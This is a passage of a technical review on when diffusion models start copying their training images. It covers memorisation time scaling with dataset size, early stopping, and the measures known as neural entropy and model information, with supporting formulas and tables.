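The large eigenvalues are about N/d times the small ones, so the network takes about N/d times as long to learn the combinations with small eigenvalues. While it learns those with large eigenvalues, the training and test errors fall together and the learned score approaches that of the true distribution. While it learns the rest, the training error keeps falling but the test error rises, because these combinations fit the individual samples. Doubling N halves the small eigenvalues, so their combinations take twice as long to learn. The U-Net's two measured times had a ratio of N/333, which is also proportional to N. If N exceeds p, which equals P/d, the network reaches the limit that George and colleagues found for unlimited training.

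Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, traced the slow group to the use of many noisy versions of each image in diffusion training. In their calculation, a network trained on a single noisy version of each sample has only the large eigenvalues. With several versions, a second group of small eigenvalues appears, and its eigenvectors contain the differences between the noise patterns added to the same sample. To fit these differences, the network has to learn that the noisy versions all came from one original.

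They tested this on greyscale faces in two ways. First, they calculated the eigenvectors for a very wide convolutional network and built denoisers from only the r strongest, which roughly equals stopping training at a certain time. With training sets of N = 256 to 3,072 faces, good images appeared at about the same r for every N, but copying began at an r proportional to N. With the smallest sets, copying began before the images looked plausible.

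In the second test, they trained an ordinary U-Net on 256 faces. The gap between the two groups of eigenvalues persisted while the share of copies rose from zero to 86%. They then repeated the training with a penalty that suppressed only the slow group. Over 10,000 steps, this model generated no copies, while the share of copies from the model without the penalty reached about 50%. The penalty did not worsen the test error. This is stronger evidence than the matching time scales, because suppressing the supposed cause also prevented the copying. However, the test covered only one very small dataset.

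Favero and colleagues have an argument that applies to a broader class of models. At low noise, the score of the empirical optimum pulls strongly towards each training sample, but only within a distance of about σ from it. Each of these regions contains only 1/N of the noisy training data, so it contributes little to the loss and the network learns it slowly. For wide networks whose training follows a linear equation, they show that

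memorisation time ≥ constant × N/σ^ν

where ν is 1 for ReLU networks and 2 for random features. Halving the noise level therefore at least doubles the time needed to fit the pull around each sample. Numerical tests with one-hidden-layer ReLU networks matched both the dependence on N and the dependence on σ.

### Stopping large networks early

Favero and colleagues trained U-Nets with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. If each parameter held one pixel value, a network could store about 163,000 images, ten times the largest set. Each network still went through a phase in which it generated no copies of training images. The errors on training and held-out images fell together, then diverged at a time roughly proportional to the number of training images, and copies appeared after that. After 262,144 steps, copies made up 1% of the output for the largest set and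 up to 100% for the smaller ones.

When training stopped at the split, the model trained on 16,384 images generated no copies and had an FID of 5.4, measured against all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. FID was lowest near this point and rose with further training. So a network with far more capacity than it needs can generate good new images if training ends early enough.

The proportionality also makes the stopping time predictable. Favero and colleagues fitted the memorisation time as a power of N using only training sets of up to 2,048 images, and their prediction for 16,384 images was off by 12%. The same pattern appeared in a 165-million-parameter masked diffusion model trained on 64 to 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text, and in Stable Diffusion when they continued its training on small sets of captioned pictures.

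Favero and colleagues also repeated Kadkhodaie and colleagues' comparison of networks trained on separate datasets, this time at N = 2,048, and followed the two networks through training. Before copying began, the two generated nearly the same face from the same noise, although they shared no training images. Afterwards their outputs diverged, and each moved towards its own training set. How much a model depends on its dataset therefore varies with training time as well as dataset size.

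The gap between training and held-out error opens before copying begins and takes little compute to measure, so it can serve as a warning for anyone who wants to stop training early. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes another warning sign, based on how sharply the loss bends when the input changes. This curvature marks the onset of copying when measured on held-out images, but on training images it rises earlier.

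In Marion and Wu's CIFAR-10 runs, the distance between generated and real images, measured in the features of an image-recognition network, fell, rose and then fell again. The curve had the same shape whether they compared with training or test images, so the cause is not overfitting in the usual sense. For part of the run, the model had a low training error but generated a distribution far from the real one. They did not find an explanation, and the effect was absent in similar experiments on ImageNet. On some datasets, then, stopping a run within the window could still produce a poor model.

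### Does the delay explain why large models rarely copy?

Marion and Wu take the position that early stopping, together with the linear growth of the memorisation time, largely settles why large diffusion models do not copy. They argue that researchers should now ask what a model learns before that time. To support this, they trained class-conditional U-Nets on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, varying one setting at a time:

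| Setting increased | Start of copying | Best quality before copying |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset size, 2,048 to 16,384 images | later, in proportion to N | better |
| Network size, 3 to 201 million parameters | earlier | better |
| Batch size, 16 to 128 images | earlier, in inverse proportion | worse |
| Learning rate, 0.00001 to 0.0004 | earlier, but less than in proportion | better |

More data and more parameters both improved quality, but they moved the start of copying in opposite directions. A single ratio of network size to dataset size therefore cannot describe both quality and when copying begins.

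The position is plausible because copying from a very large dataset would take so many training steps to begin. At 300 steps per image, a dataset of a billion images would need 300 billion steps. Bonnaire and colleagues took about 50 hours to run two million steps on two graphics processors, so the same small network would have to train for more than 800 years. The number of steps per image varies between networks, however. In the 500-million-parameter networks of Favero and colleagues, copies appeared within 16 steps per image at N = 16,384. Even at that rate, a billion images would need 16 billion steps. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, since the largest dataset in these experiments is about 30,000 times smaller than a billion images.

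Other evidence suggests that the delay is only part of the explanation. Gu and colleagues trained for the same number of epochs at every dataset size, so with a fixed batch size every run had the same number of steps per image. The share of copies still fell steeply as N grew. If only the memorisation time mattered, copying would have started at the same epoch in every run and been about equally common at the end. Some of the difference must therefore arise after copying begins. Marion and Wu observed that copies then accumulate more slowly in larger datasets, which would produce such a decline. A shortage of model capacity could also contribute.

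The memorisation time also averages over images that a network learns at different speeds. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that copies of typical samples appear earlier in training than copies of rare ones, even when no sample occurs twice. Experiments by Gu and colleagues suggest that distinct labels can also make copying begin earlier. A law measured mostly on unlabelled images may therefore overestimate the memorisation time of a model trained on distinctive captions.

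Limited capacity cannot explain why a network does not copy at first, since the one that Favero and colleagues stopped early could have memorised far more images than it was trained on. Some of the evidence for the capacity account also fits the timing account. If memorisation time is proportional to N divided by width, a wider network will copy a larger dataset within the same number of steps, which is the pattern that *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* reports.

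Training time also tests the theories of local denoisers. A U-Net's architecture stays the same throughout training, yet the network first generates new images and later copies, so a limited view cannot permanently prevent copying in such a network. The delay before copying does not depend on a limited view either, because it also appears in the random-feature network, which uses the whole input at once. Local views may still explain what a network learns first, because the resemblance that Hunt and colleagues found was closest early in training.

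### When copying begins before the model is good

Early stopping helps only if the model becomes good before it begins to copy. There is no exact test of what a model has learned from natural images, so researchers have used artificial data that follow known rules.

Favero and colleagues generated strings from a grammar with several levels of rules. A network needed about 4,096 strings to learn all the rules of one such grammar. When trained on 16,384 strings, it generated valid new strings well before it began to copy, but when trained on 256, it generated valid strings only by copying. In a deeper grammar that required about 10,000 strings, a network trained on 1,024 learned the lower levels, which govern neighbouring symbols, but never learned the deepest level. Two networks trained on separate sets of strings nevertheless learned the same incomplete rules and agreed closely until copying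 began.

Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, varied the difficulty of the rule directly. They trained diffusion transformers on patterns of 36 black or white pixels, divided into groups of G pixels, each of which had to contain an even number of one colour. The time to learn the rule grew about tenfold with each extra pixel, from roughly 1,000 steps at G = 2 to 100,000 at G = 4. The memorisation time hardly depended on the rule:

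memorisation time ≈ 35 × N^1.14 steps

At N = 4,096 this gives about 460,000 steps. Copying began before the network could learn the G = 6 rule from 1,024 or 2,048 patterns, but the network learned it from 4,096 or more. No network learned a rule with G of 9 or more within a million steps. More data can thus delay copying long enough for a network to learn a rule, although sufficiently hard rules may still not be learned.

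Wang, Finn and Liu also measured the denoising error at each noise level. After copying began, the errors on training and held-out patterns differed only for σ between about 0.2 and 2. In this range, the noise is comparable to the distance between neighbouring patterns, so the network has to determine which pattern to restore. At lower noise, the pattern is already clear and only the last details have to be restored. This suggests that a model could learn the details of its training images without copying whole images.

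### Quality without copying on very small datasets

Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, built a training method on this idea. Before training, they choose a noise level σₙ and make one noisy copy y of every training image at that level. At noise levels below σₙ, the network trains on the clean images as usual. Above σₙ, it trains only on the noisy copies, to which the program adds further noise to obtain x. Since the network no longer has the clean image as a target, the loss becomes

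‖(1 − σₙ²/σ²) D(x, σ) + (σₙ²/σ²) x − y‖²

The expression before the minus sign is the best estimate of y if D(x, σ) is the best estimate of the clean image. With σₙ = 1 and σ = 2, it is 0.75 D + 0.25 x. This loss leads to the same denoiser as the ordinary loss if data is unlimited. When there are few training images, a network with a perfect fit reproduces the noisy copies at level σₙ, and one noisy copy does not determine the clean image. The layout of a generated image, which the model sets at high noise, is then less likely to come from a single training image, but the fine detail can still come from the training set.

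They trained models on 300, 1,000 and 3,000 images and tuned σₙ so that FID matched or improved on standard training. To find copies, they compared the features of each generated image with those of its nearest training image. The results for FFHQ faces, using the strictest of their three similarity thresholds, were:

| Training faces | FID, standard | FID, new method | Copies, standard | Copies, new method |
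|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 16.21 | 15.05 | 47.9% | 29.9% |
| 1,000 | 12.26 | 11.30 | 33.9% | 7.5% |
| 3,000 | 6.42 | 6.46 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

On 300 CIFAR-10 images, the share of copies fell from 56.6% to 9.6%, and FID improved slightly. Much of the copying in standard training on very small datasets therefore does not improve image quality. The advantage shrinks as the dataset grows, and at 3,000 faces there was little copying to remove.

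Some reuse of training detail does seem to help. When a model trained only on noisy images, at every noise level, its share of copies on 300 faces fell to 10.6%, but FID worsened to 27.92. Shah and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for this. Suppose the data consist of many kinds of image, some so rare that the training set has only one example. They prove that

expected error ≥ error on kinds not in the training set + c × error on kinds with one example

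The factor c is large when many kinds of image have a frequency of about 1/N, so a model must fit images that are the only examples of their kind to be accurate. Strong noise makes different kinds indistinguishable, so rare kinds merge with common ones and c shrinks. By this argument, fitting single examples helps only at low noise. The bound treats one noise level at a time and measures denoising error, so it does not prove that a full model can generate good images without copying.

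The method's effect also depends on the cause of the copying. Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned images, a setting where captions are the main cause. The method alone lowered the average similarity between a generated image and its nearest training image only from 0.378 to 0.373. A separate technique that counters copying through captions lowered it to 0.208, and combining the two lowered it to 0.192.

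## Neural entropy: measuring what the network has learned about the data

Premkumar (2024) proposed neural entropy as a measure, in nats, of everything a network has learned. Copy counts and memorisation times show only when the network begins to reproduce its training images. Neural entropy is based on the fact that data lose a definite amount of information as they diffuse into noise, and a network must restore that information to turn noise back into data.

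### The information that noise destroys

In a common version of the noising process, each small step shrinks the sample slightly and then adds fresh noise:

x(t + dt) = √(1 − β dt) × x(t) + √(β dt) × z

The time t runs from 0, where the data are clean, to T, and β sets how fast the noise enters. Because of the shrinking, every dataset ends up as the same pure noise, in which each of the d values is an independent draw from the standard bell curve. The process produces entropy, and the amount equals the loss of divergence from pure noise:

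entropy produced = KL(data ‖ pure noise) − KL(data at time T ‖ pure noise)

If the process runs long enough, the last term is almost zero. The entropy produced is also an integral over the whole process:

entropy produced = ∫ (β/2) × average of ‖score(x) + x‖² dt

The score of pure noise at x is −x, so score(x) + x is the difference between the scores of the noisy data and pure noise. If the data were already pure noise, this difference would be zero at every step and the process would produce no entropy.

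For a single data value that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v, the entropy produced is ½(v − ln v − 1) nats. This is zero for v = 1, 0.70 nats for v = 0.1, 1.81 for v = 0.01 and 4.11 for v = 0.0001. As v falls below 1, the data have lower entropy and a model needs more information to generate them from noise. The amount is infinite for data confined to exact points, for the same reason that an exact real number has infinitely many digits.

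### The part the network supplies

A trained network only approximates the score. Neural entropy is the same integral with the network's score in place of the true one:

neural entropy = ∫ (β/2) × average of ‖network's score(x) + x‖² dt

For a perfectly trained network, neural entropy equals the entropy produced. To estimate it, Premkumar takes an image, adds noise for a random time t, runs the network once to get its score, and computes the squared length of the sum of the score and the noisy image x. Weighting each result by β/2 and averaging over many images and times gives the integral. The estimate takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any images. Premkumar averaged over 1,000 test images and cut the integral off at t = 10⁻⁵.

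A change of variables expresses neural entropy through the denoiser D and the noise level σ, with x = x₀ + σz as before:

neural entropy = ∫ average of ‖D(x, σ) − x/(1 + σ²)‖² σ⁻³ dσ

The term x/(1 + σ²) is what the best denoiser would output if the training data were pure noise with variance 1. Neural entropy thus adds up, over all noise levels, how far the network's estimates are from those of a denoiser for data with no structure. The factor σ⁻³ gives the most weight to low noise levels, where images differ only in fine detail.

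An imperfect network can supply more information than ends up in the images. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026), which uses a diffusion model to turn an input into a compact random code, relies on an inequality between the two quantities. The information in the images, measured by the divergence between the model's outputs and pure noise, cannot exceed the information the network supplies, measured by the neural entropy along the model's own path.

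### Measurements as the dataset grows

Premkumar trained U-Nets on subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured neural entropy for each subset size. It rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N:

neural entropy ≈ a + b ln N

where a and b depend on the images, the network and the noising process. On such a curve each further sample adds about b/N. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 images adds as much as going from 25,000 to 50,000, about 0.69b nats in both cases.

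On data from mixtures of Gaussian clusters, a plain network without the U-Net's convolutions showed the opposite trend, with larger neural entropy at small N. Premkumar (2026) explains in *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* that when samples are sparse, the model tends to concentrate its output around them, and producing this narrow distribution takes more information than producing the true, wider one.

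In the NeurIPS 2025 version, Premkumar interprets the image results as compression. Storing every image separately would require an amount of storage proportional to N, but neural entropy rises only as ln N, so the network must compress the images together far better than it could one by one. This interpretation requires neural entropy to be a total for the whole dataset, which its definition does not support.

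### One image or the whole dataset

Neural entropy is an average over samples. Premkumar derives the entropy produced from the probability that n random noise vectors would happen to be distributed like the data. He takes minus the logarithm of that probability and divides it by n to get an amount per vector.

For example, a program that turns flips of a fair coin into flips that come up heads 90% of the time has to supply 0.53 bits per flip, the divergence between the two coins. The only thing it stores is the number 0.9. The 0.53 figure doesn't measure the program's size, and it would be the same whether the 0.9 was estimated from a hundred flips or a million.

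For CIFAR-10, neural entropy should therefore be compared with the size of one image file, which is 24,576 bits (about 17,000 nats) uncompressed, not with the size of all 50,000. Even this comparison is loose, because neural entropy depends on the noising process. If the process does not end in standard Gaussian noise, the reference distribution changes, and so does the amount of information. Neural entropy also depends on where the integral stops, because a diffusion process can resolve ever finer differences as the noise falls, while an image file stores each value in 8 bits.

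### What a perfect memoriser would supply

We can also test the compression reading by calculating the neural entropy of a model that has memorised its training set. This calculation is based on standard formulas, not a published result.

Take a denoiser that equals the empirical optimum for N distinct training images, and average over noisy versions of those images. The error of an optimal denoiser is uncorrelated with anything computed from the noisy image. The squared difference between its output and x/(1 + σ²) is therefore, on average, the difference between two errors:

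neural entropy = ∫ (error of the pure-noise denoiser − error of the empirical optimum) σ⁻³ dσ

The error of the pure-noise denoiser depends only on the average squared length of the images, so its integral does not change with N if the added images are about as bright and contrasty as the others. For the empirical optimum, Mirafzali and Marinescu state the formula that is needed. The entropy of data that take separate, discrete values equals the error of the best denoiser integrated over all noise levels, which in the present notation is ∫ error × σ⁻³ dσ. For N equally likely images that entropy is ln N. Subtracting gives

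neural entropy of a memoriser ≈ d ln(1/σ_min) − ln N

where σ_min is the lowest noise level in the integral, the pixel values have an average square of 1, and σ_min is small enough for the noisy versions of different training images not to overlap. As N grows, the information that the memoriser supplies falls by ln N, because it has to narrow the noise down to one of N places instead of a single one.

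The table applies the formula to 32-by-32 colour images and sets it beside the size of the uncompressed files.

| N | Memoriser, σ_min = 0.01 (nats) | Memoriser, σ_min = 0.001 (nats) | All N image files (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,147 | 21,221 | 17,035 |
| 1,000 | 14,140 | 21,214 | 17 million |
| 50,000 | 14,136 | 21,210 | 852 million |

A model that stored all 50,000 images exactly would have a neural entropy of about 21,000 nats, some 40,000 times less than the content of the files. Comparing neural entropy with total file size would therefore suggest extreme compression, even though the model had compressed nothing. Moving the cut-off from 0.01 to 0.001 changes the neural entropy by about 7,000 nats, hundreds of times more than increasing N from 1 to 50,000 does.

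The memoriser's figure also has a simple relation to the correct one. If I is the mutual information between a clean image and its noisy version at σ_min, then

memoriser's neural entropy − correct value = I − ln N

Hunt and colleagues use the same comparison of I with ln N to determine whether the weights collapse. They also proved a version for a single noisy input, which replaces I with the divergence between the distribution of clean images that could have produced that input and the distribution of all clean images. The surplus information that a memoriser supplies is therefore the amount by which ln N falls short of the value needed to prevent collapse. If the training images are pure noise, the correct neural entropy is zero, so at σ_min = 0.001 all 21,210 nats for N = 50,000 would be surplus.

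The result changes if the average is over test images, as in Premkumar's measurements. At low noise the empirical optimum returns the nearest training image, however different it is from the test image. If the two differ by 0.1 in a typical pixel value and σ_min = 0.001, the integral is about 15 million nats, hundreds of times its value on training images. This value would also fall as N grew, because a larger training set contains closer neighbours. A memoriser's neural entropy therefore falls with N whether the average is over training or test images. The U-Nets' neural entropy rose, so the increase does not reflect a growing number of stored images. The plain network's results on Gaussian mixtures do change in the direction that memorisation would produce, but any model that overfits sparse samples would show the same trend.

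*Entropy Estimates from Stochastic Interpolants* (Rauscher, 2026) uses the same logarithm for a memorising model. Stochastic interpolants are a family of generative models that includes diffusion models, and the paper estimates a distribution's entropy from the two functions such a model learns, its velocity and its score. Rauscher expects a model that has memorised M samples to have an entropy of magnitude ln M. The paper prints it as −k_B ln M, where k_B is a physical constant that sets the units, but a choice among M equally likely states has an entropy of +ln M. When the entropy of the output rises by ln M, the information needed to reach it from noise falls by ln M, as in the calculation for images.

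The experiment used a chain of ten interacting spins, each described by one angle, for which theory gives the exact entropy. This entropy is 5.144 nats below that of ten independent angles. With one training sample (M = 1), the model clearly reproduced that sample. With about 100 samples, the estimate had returned to the exact value. The experiment confirms memorisation at the smallest M but provides little evidence about the ln M law over a wider range. A lack of storage capacity does not explain the quick recovery, since each network had 3,488 parameters and 100 samples contain only 1,000 numbers.

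### Why the U-Nets' neural entropy might rise

Neural entropy may grow with N partly because the models with more images also trained for longer. Premkumar trained every CIFAR-10 model for 200 epochs, so a model with 50,000 images received 50 times as many training steps as one with 1,000. At a batch size of 128, for example, that would be about 78,000 steps against 1,600. Bonnaire and colleagues' U-Net needed about 100,000 steps to generate good images. Premkumar also notes that neural entropy stays below its true value when a network has not trained long enough to absorb all the information. Training every subset for the same number of steps would separate the effect of dataset size from that of training time.

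The U-Nets were also trained for only 200 epochs, while Gu and colleagues trained for 40,000 to find their copying thresholds. At 200 epochs, the U-Nets may not have begun to copy even from the small subsets. If so, their neural entropy would reflect how much of the common structure of images they had learned so far.

More data could also raise neural entropy by teaching the network to render finer detail. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on few images produce smooth, average-looking faces, and fine detail takes a lot of information to produce. In that case, neural entropy would rise towards its value for the true distribution, and the rise would eventually have to stop because that distribution does not change with N. The logarithm could then describe only a limited range of dataset sizes.

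### A classical law that looks similar

Statistics has a well-known law with the same form. N samples carry about

(k/2) ln N nats

of information about the k parameters of a smooth model, plus a constant. The learner that estimates a mean drawn from a bell curve of variance 1 is the case k = 1, with ½ ln(1 + N) nats, and learning k independent means gives k times as much. Each further sample adds about k/(2N) nats, since the parameters are already well determined when it arrives.

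The classical law measures the information the whole dataset gives about the parameters, while neural entropy measures the information the model supplies for one generated sample. Setting b equal to k/2 therefore doesn't justify concluding that a U-Net gradually determines some number of effective parameters. Suppose the toy learner generates new numbers from a bell curve of variance 1 centred on its estimated mean, starting from noise centred on zero. The information it must supply is half the square of its estimate, which averages ½(1 + 1/N) nats. This falls as N grows, whereas the information in the classical law rises.

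| N | Nats the learner holds about the true mean | Nats supplied per generated number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 | 0.550 |
| 100 | 2.31 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 3.45 | 0.5005 |

The learner's information about the mean keeps growing with the logarithm of N, but the information it supplies for each generated number approaches half a nat, with a correction that shrinks as 1/N. The neural entropy of a well-trained parametric model should therefore level off. The logarithmic growth in the U-Nets needs another explanation, such as incomplete training or structure that keeps appearing as the dataset grows. Measuring b for networks of several widths, all trained to the same degree, would show whether b roughly tracks a parameter count.

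### Texture, correlation and labels

In the 2026 paper, Premkumar splits the entropy produced into parts that correspond to different kinds of structure:

KL(data ‖ pure noise) = sum over values of KL(each value ‖ its noise) + total correlation

The sum covers the range and shape of each individual pixel value's distribution. Total correlation measures how strongly the values depend on one another. Two neighbouring pixels that each follow a standard normal distribution and have correlation ρ add nothing to the sum, but they add −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats to the total correlation. This is 0.83 nats at ρ = 0.9, 1.96 at 0.99 and 3.11 at 0.999, and it grows without limit as the pixels become identical.

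Images are full of such near-duplicates, because neighbouring pixels in a texture are almost equal. Real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values, and a network must supply information fastest at the end of generation, when it pushes the sample onto this sheet. On CIFAR-10, this rate rose sharply as the noise approached zero. Most of a pixel-space model's neural entropy is therefore information about fine texture, which different images share, so a network would learn it from almost any large set of photographs.

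Labels add very little. A model that receives a label y for each image supplies, on average, an additional amount equal to the mutual information between images and labels:

neural entropy with labels ≈ neural entropy without labels + I(image; label)

This addition cannot exceed the entropy of the labels, which is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, for ten equally common classes. In Premkumar's image models, it was between 0.01% and 0.1% of the total. Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, had about ten times the neural entropy of MNIST but only twice the label information.

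Premkumar tested where in the diffusion process label information enters by pairing a diffusion model with an encoder that compressed each image into two short codes. The denoiser received one code at low noise levels and the other at high noise levels. Premkumar trained the network on MNIST without the digit labels. When the low-noise range covered a tenth of the process, the high-noise codes clustered by digit and the low-noise codes did not. When Premkumar extended that range, the low-noise codes contained more information about the digit.

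The formula for labels also fits the copying that Gu and colleagues produced by giving each image a different label. The label information is then ln N, which cancels the −ln N in a memoriser's neural entropy, so the model supplies as much information for each image as if it had memorised only that one. This is again an inference, not a result from Premkumar's papers. With 50,000 images, the labels would add only 10.8 nats out of thousands, yet labels of this kind turned a network that copied nothing into one that mostly copied. Neural entropy can therefore change very little even when memorisation changes a lot.

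Measurements on photographs can't be checked against the true value, because the true score is unknown, so Premkumar used Gaussian data, for which the true value is known. When the data varied very little in some directions, as image data does, the networks did not learn all the information, especially at low noise. Their estimates of the label information stayed accurate because the errors in the scores with and without labels cancelled. The difference between two neural entropies may therefore be more reliable than either value.

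### A thermodynamic test for copying

Neural entropy adds up the squared length of score(x) + x over the whole process. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity*, look at the same squared length at one moment, the end of generation. In thermodynamic terms, their criterion is the rate at which the process loses free energy:

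Φ = −(β/2) × average of ‖network's score(x) + x‖²

The test averages over samples the model generates, so it needs no training images. For a model that has memorised separate points, the squared length grows as d/σ² when σ approaches zero, regardless of the number of training images. If Φ stays moderate, the network cannot have learned the abrupt pull towards single images that copying requires.

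Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained CIFAR-10 model on small subsets for 50,000 epochs. They counted copies using a distance based on the features of an image-recognition network. The share of copies was 99.8% with 100 images, 94.5% with 200, 3.7% with 1,000 and 0.4% with 20,000, and the criterion near the end of generation changed with it. They also turned the criterion into a training penalty, which applies when the squared length exceeds a set fraction of the memoriser's value. On a model of celebrity faces, this cut the share of near-copies from 28.5% to 0.05% and improved FID from 24.3 to 14.4. Penalising the score alone, without adding x, reduced copying at similar settings but badly degraded the images, with an FID of 156.

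Kim and colleagues state that a large Φ does not prove memorisation. The thin sheet that Premkumar describes shows why. If images could vary in only m of the d possible directions, a network that had learned the true distribution perfectly would still have a squared length that grew as (d − m)/σ². With d = 3,072 and m = 100, that is 97% of the value for a network that memorises. A small Φ is therefore stronger evidence against memorisation than a large Φ is for it, and the test works best when a comparable network that does not copy is available as a reference.

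## Model information: measuring how far outputs depend on the particular dataset

Neural entropy compares a trained network with a denoiser for pure noise, so most of it is information that any large set of photographs would have supplied. Model information instead compares the network with others of the same kind trained on different datasets from the same source, to find the information that depends on its particular dataset.

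### The definition and its precursor

Pai and colleagues define model information as the mutual information between a trained model and one image it generates. The model is random because its training set is N samples drawn at random from a source. Model information measures how much someone who knows every model that could have been trained would learn from the image about which one generated it. It is zero if every training set leads to the same distribution of images. It is ln 8, or 2.1 nats, if there are eight equally likely models whose outputs never overlap. It is infinite if each model generates only exact copies of its own training photographs and the source never runs out of new photographs.

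The learner that averages N numbers falls between these extremes. Suppose it generates new numbers from a bell curve of variance 1 centred on its average. From one training set to another, the average scatters with variance 1/N, and the model information is

½ ln(1 + 1/N) nats

The generated number carries 0.048 nats of information about the dataset for N = 10 and 0.005 nats for N = 100. The average of the N numbers carries an unlimited amount, but the scatter of the generated number hides nearly all of that information.

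*On the Generalization of Diffusion Model* (Yi, Sun and Li, 2023) had already proposed the mutual information between a generated sample and the training set as a measure of generalisation. If training involves no randomness, the training set determines the model and the two definitions coincide. The paper splits a generative model's error into the distance between the generated and true distributions and the dependence of the samples on the training set. When N is large, a program that returns random training images has a small distance error, but its samples depend heavily on the training set.

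For the empirical optimum, they found that the mutual information is infinite if generation is deterministic. If each step adds fresh noise, it is finite, but the first term of their upper bound is about R²/(2β²), where R is an upper limit on the size of a sample and β is the smallest noise variance in the process. At the usual β of 0.0001, this term is about 50 million times R², so the bound is compatible with almost any amount of copying.

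They had no way to estimate the mutual information for a trained network, so they compared a U-Net trained on CIFAR-10 with the empirical optimum, starting both from the same 50,000 noise images. The two diverged during generation. Nearly all of the optimum's images were in the training set, compared with almost none of the U-Net's. When generation started from partly noised test images, the U-Net almost recovered the originals, but the optimum could not.

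### Turning score differences into nats

Model information is also an average divergence, between the outputs of one model and the pooled outputs of all the models that training could have produced:

model information = average of KL(one model's outputs ‖ pooled outputs)

Computing this directly for images would require each model's probability density in thousands of dimensions. Pai and colleagues get round the problem by adding noise. At a very high noise level the outputs of all models look alike, and the divergence is zero. As the noise falls, the divergence grows at a rate proportional to the squared difference between the model's score and the pool's score. In terms of denoisers, the total down to a noise level σ_min is

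model information = ∫ average of ‖D(x, σ) − D_pool(x, σ)‖² σ⁻³ dσ

Here x is a noisy version of an image that the model with denoiser D generated, and D_pool is the best denoiser for someone who doesn't know which model that was. D_pool averages the denoisers of all possible models, weighting each denoiser by the probability that its model produced x, much as the empirical optimum weights training images. For the averaging learner, the integral can be solved by hand and again equals ½ ln(1 + 1/N).

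Model information can also be read as the sum, over all noise levels, of how much better one could denoise an image after learning which model had made it. Mirafzali and Marinescu state the general result that, as the signal-to-noise ratio 1/σ² rises, the information a noisy sample holds about the clean one grows at a rate equal to half the error of the best denoiser. Applying this once with the model known and once with it unknown, then subtracting, gives the integral above.

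The integrand is close to the variance between denoisers in the experiments on separate datasets. Those experiments also compared pictures generated from the same starting noise, which is a more specific test. Wang and colleagues explain why this test suits diffusion models. The random inputs of a GAN (generative adversarial network, another kind of image generator) have no fixed orientation, so two GANs could learn the same distribution and still turn the same input into different pictures. Model information would be zero for such a pair because it compares whole distributions.

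### Estimating it from four networks

D_pool involves every model that training could have produced, but Pai and colleagues train only four per setting, each on its own random training set. They use two as the pool and compare the other two with it. To weight the two networks in the pool, they calculate each network's density at x with a formula from *Information-Theoretic Diffusion* (Kong and colleagues, 2023). The formula obtains the density from denoising errors. If a network restores noisy versions of x better than a simple Gaussian model does, x has a higher density under that network.

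The pool must exclude the networks under evaluation. If it included them, the estimate could never exceed the logarithm of the number of networks (0.69 nats for two), however much they copied their training data. Excluding them makes the estimate an upper bound, because any error in the pooled denoiser can only increase it on average.

On Fashion-MNIST, Pai and colleagues trained ten networks per setting to test how the number of networks affects the estimates. Estimates from four networks were on average 7% higher than estimates from all ten, with individual estimates ranging from 10% lower to 18% higher. They call this accuracy surprising and have no formal explanation for it.

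The estimate could easily have failed, as a rough calculation for CIFAR-10 shows. If the networks reproduced the empirical optimum exactly, their model information would be about 13,600 nats at the noise level where the integral stops. But two CIFAR-10 images typically lie 39 units apart when pixels run from −1 to 1, and the lowest σ is 0.0063, so the divergence of one such network from a pool of two others would be about 39²/(2 × 0.0063²), or 19 million nats. Pai and colleagues' fits put the maximum at 19,500 to 31,300 nats. The estimate is usable only because trained networks evidently do not pull an unfamiliar image towards their own training images as the optimum would.

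### A bound on copying

Low model information limits copying. For any test that decides whether a sample is a copy, Pai and colleagues prove that

share of copies ≤ share by chance + √(1 − e^(−I))

where I is the model information. The share by chance is how often the pooled outputs would count as copies of this training set, which need not be zero if the source is full of plain or repetitive images. A second version replaces the root with √(I/2), which is tighter for small I. At 0.02 nats, copying can exceed chance by at most 10 percentage points. To bring that down to one point, I has to be 0.0002 nats.

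No image model in the study comes near such values. The lowest estimates on ImageNet are above 200 nats. At that level the root is practically 1, so the bound rules nothing out. The link between model information and copying in real networks is therefore an observed correlation.

### A Gaussian case with an exact answer

To find out what shape the curve should have, Pai and colleagues solved a model in which each data point consists of d independent values of variance 1. The learner uses only the covariance of its N training samples and generates from a Gaussian with that covariance.

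If N is below d, the training samples span only N of the d directions, and so does everything the learner generates. Another learner, with other samples, has a different set of directions, which makes the two easy to tell apart. Each missing direction adds ln(1/σ) nats, where σ is the small amount of noise that stops the answer from being infinite. Once N exceeds d, every direction is present and only the variances differ from one learner to the next. With η = N/d and both N and d large, the model information per dimension is

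- for N below d: (1 − η) ln(1/σ) + ½[η ln η + η + (1 − η) ln(1 − η)]
- for N above d: ½[1 + (η − 1) ln(1 − 1/η)]

| N/d | Nats per dimension, σ = 0.1 | Nats per dimension, σ = 0.01 | d/(4N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.96 | 4.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 2.21 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

These formulas are approximations for small noise. They are least accurate at N = d, where they give 0.50 at σ = 0.1 and the full expression gives 0.41.

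When N is much larger than d, the values follow d/(4N). The learned variances scatter around the true value of 1 with a typical error proportional to √(d/N). The divergence between two similar distributions grows with the square of their difference, so here it falls as 1/N. The variance of Wang and colleagues' linear denoisers also falls as 1/N because of the same sampling error. Below N = d, the values depend heavily on the noise level, and a tenfold drop in σ roughly doubles them.

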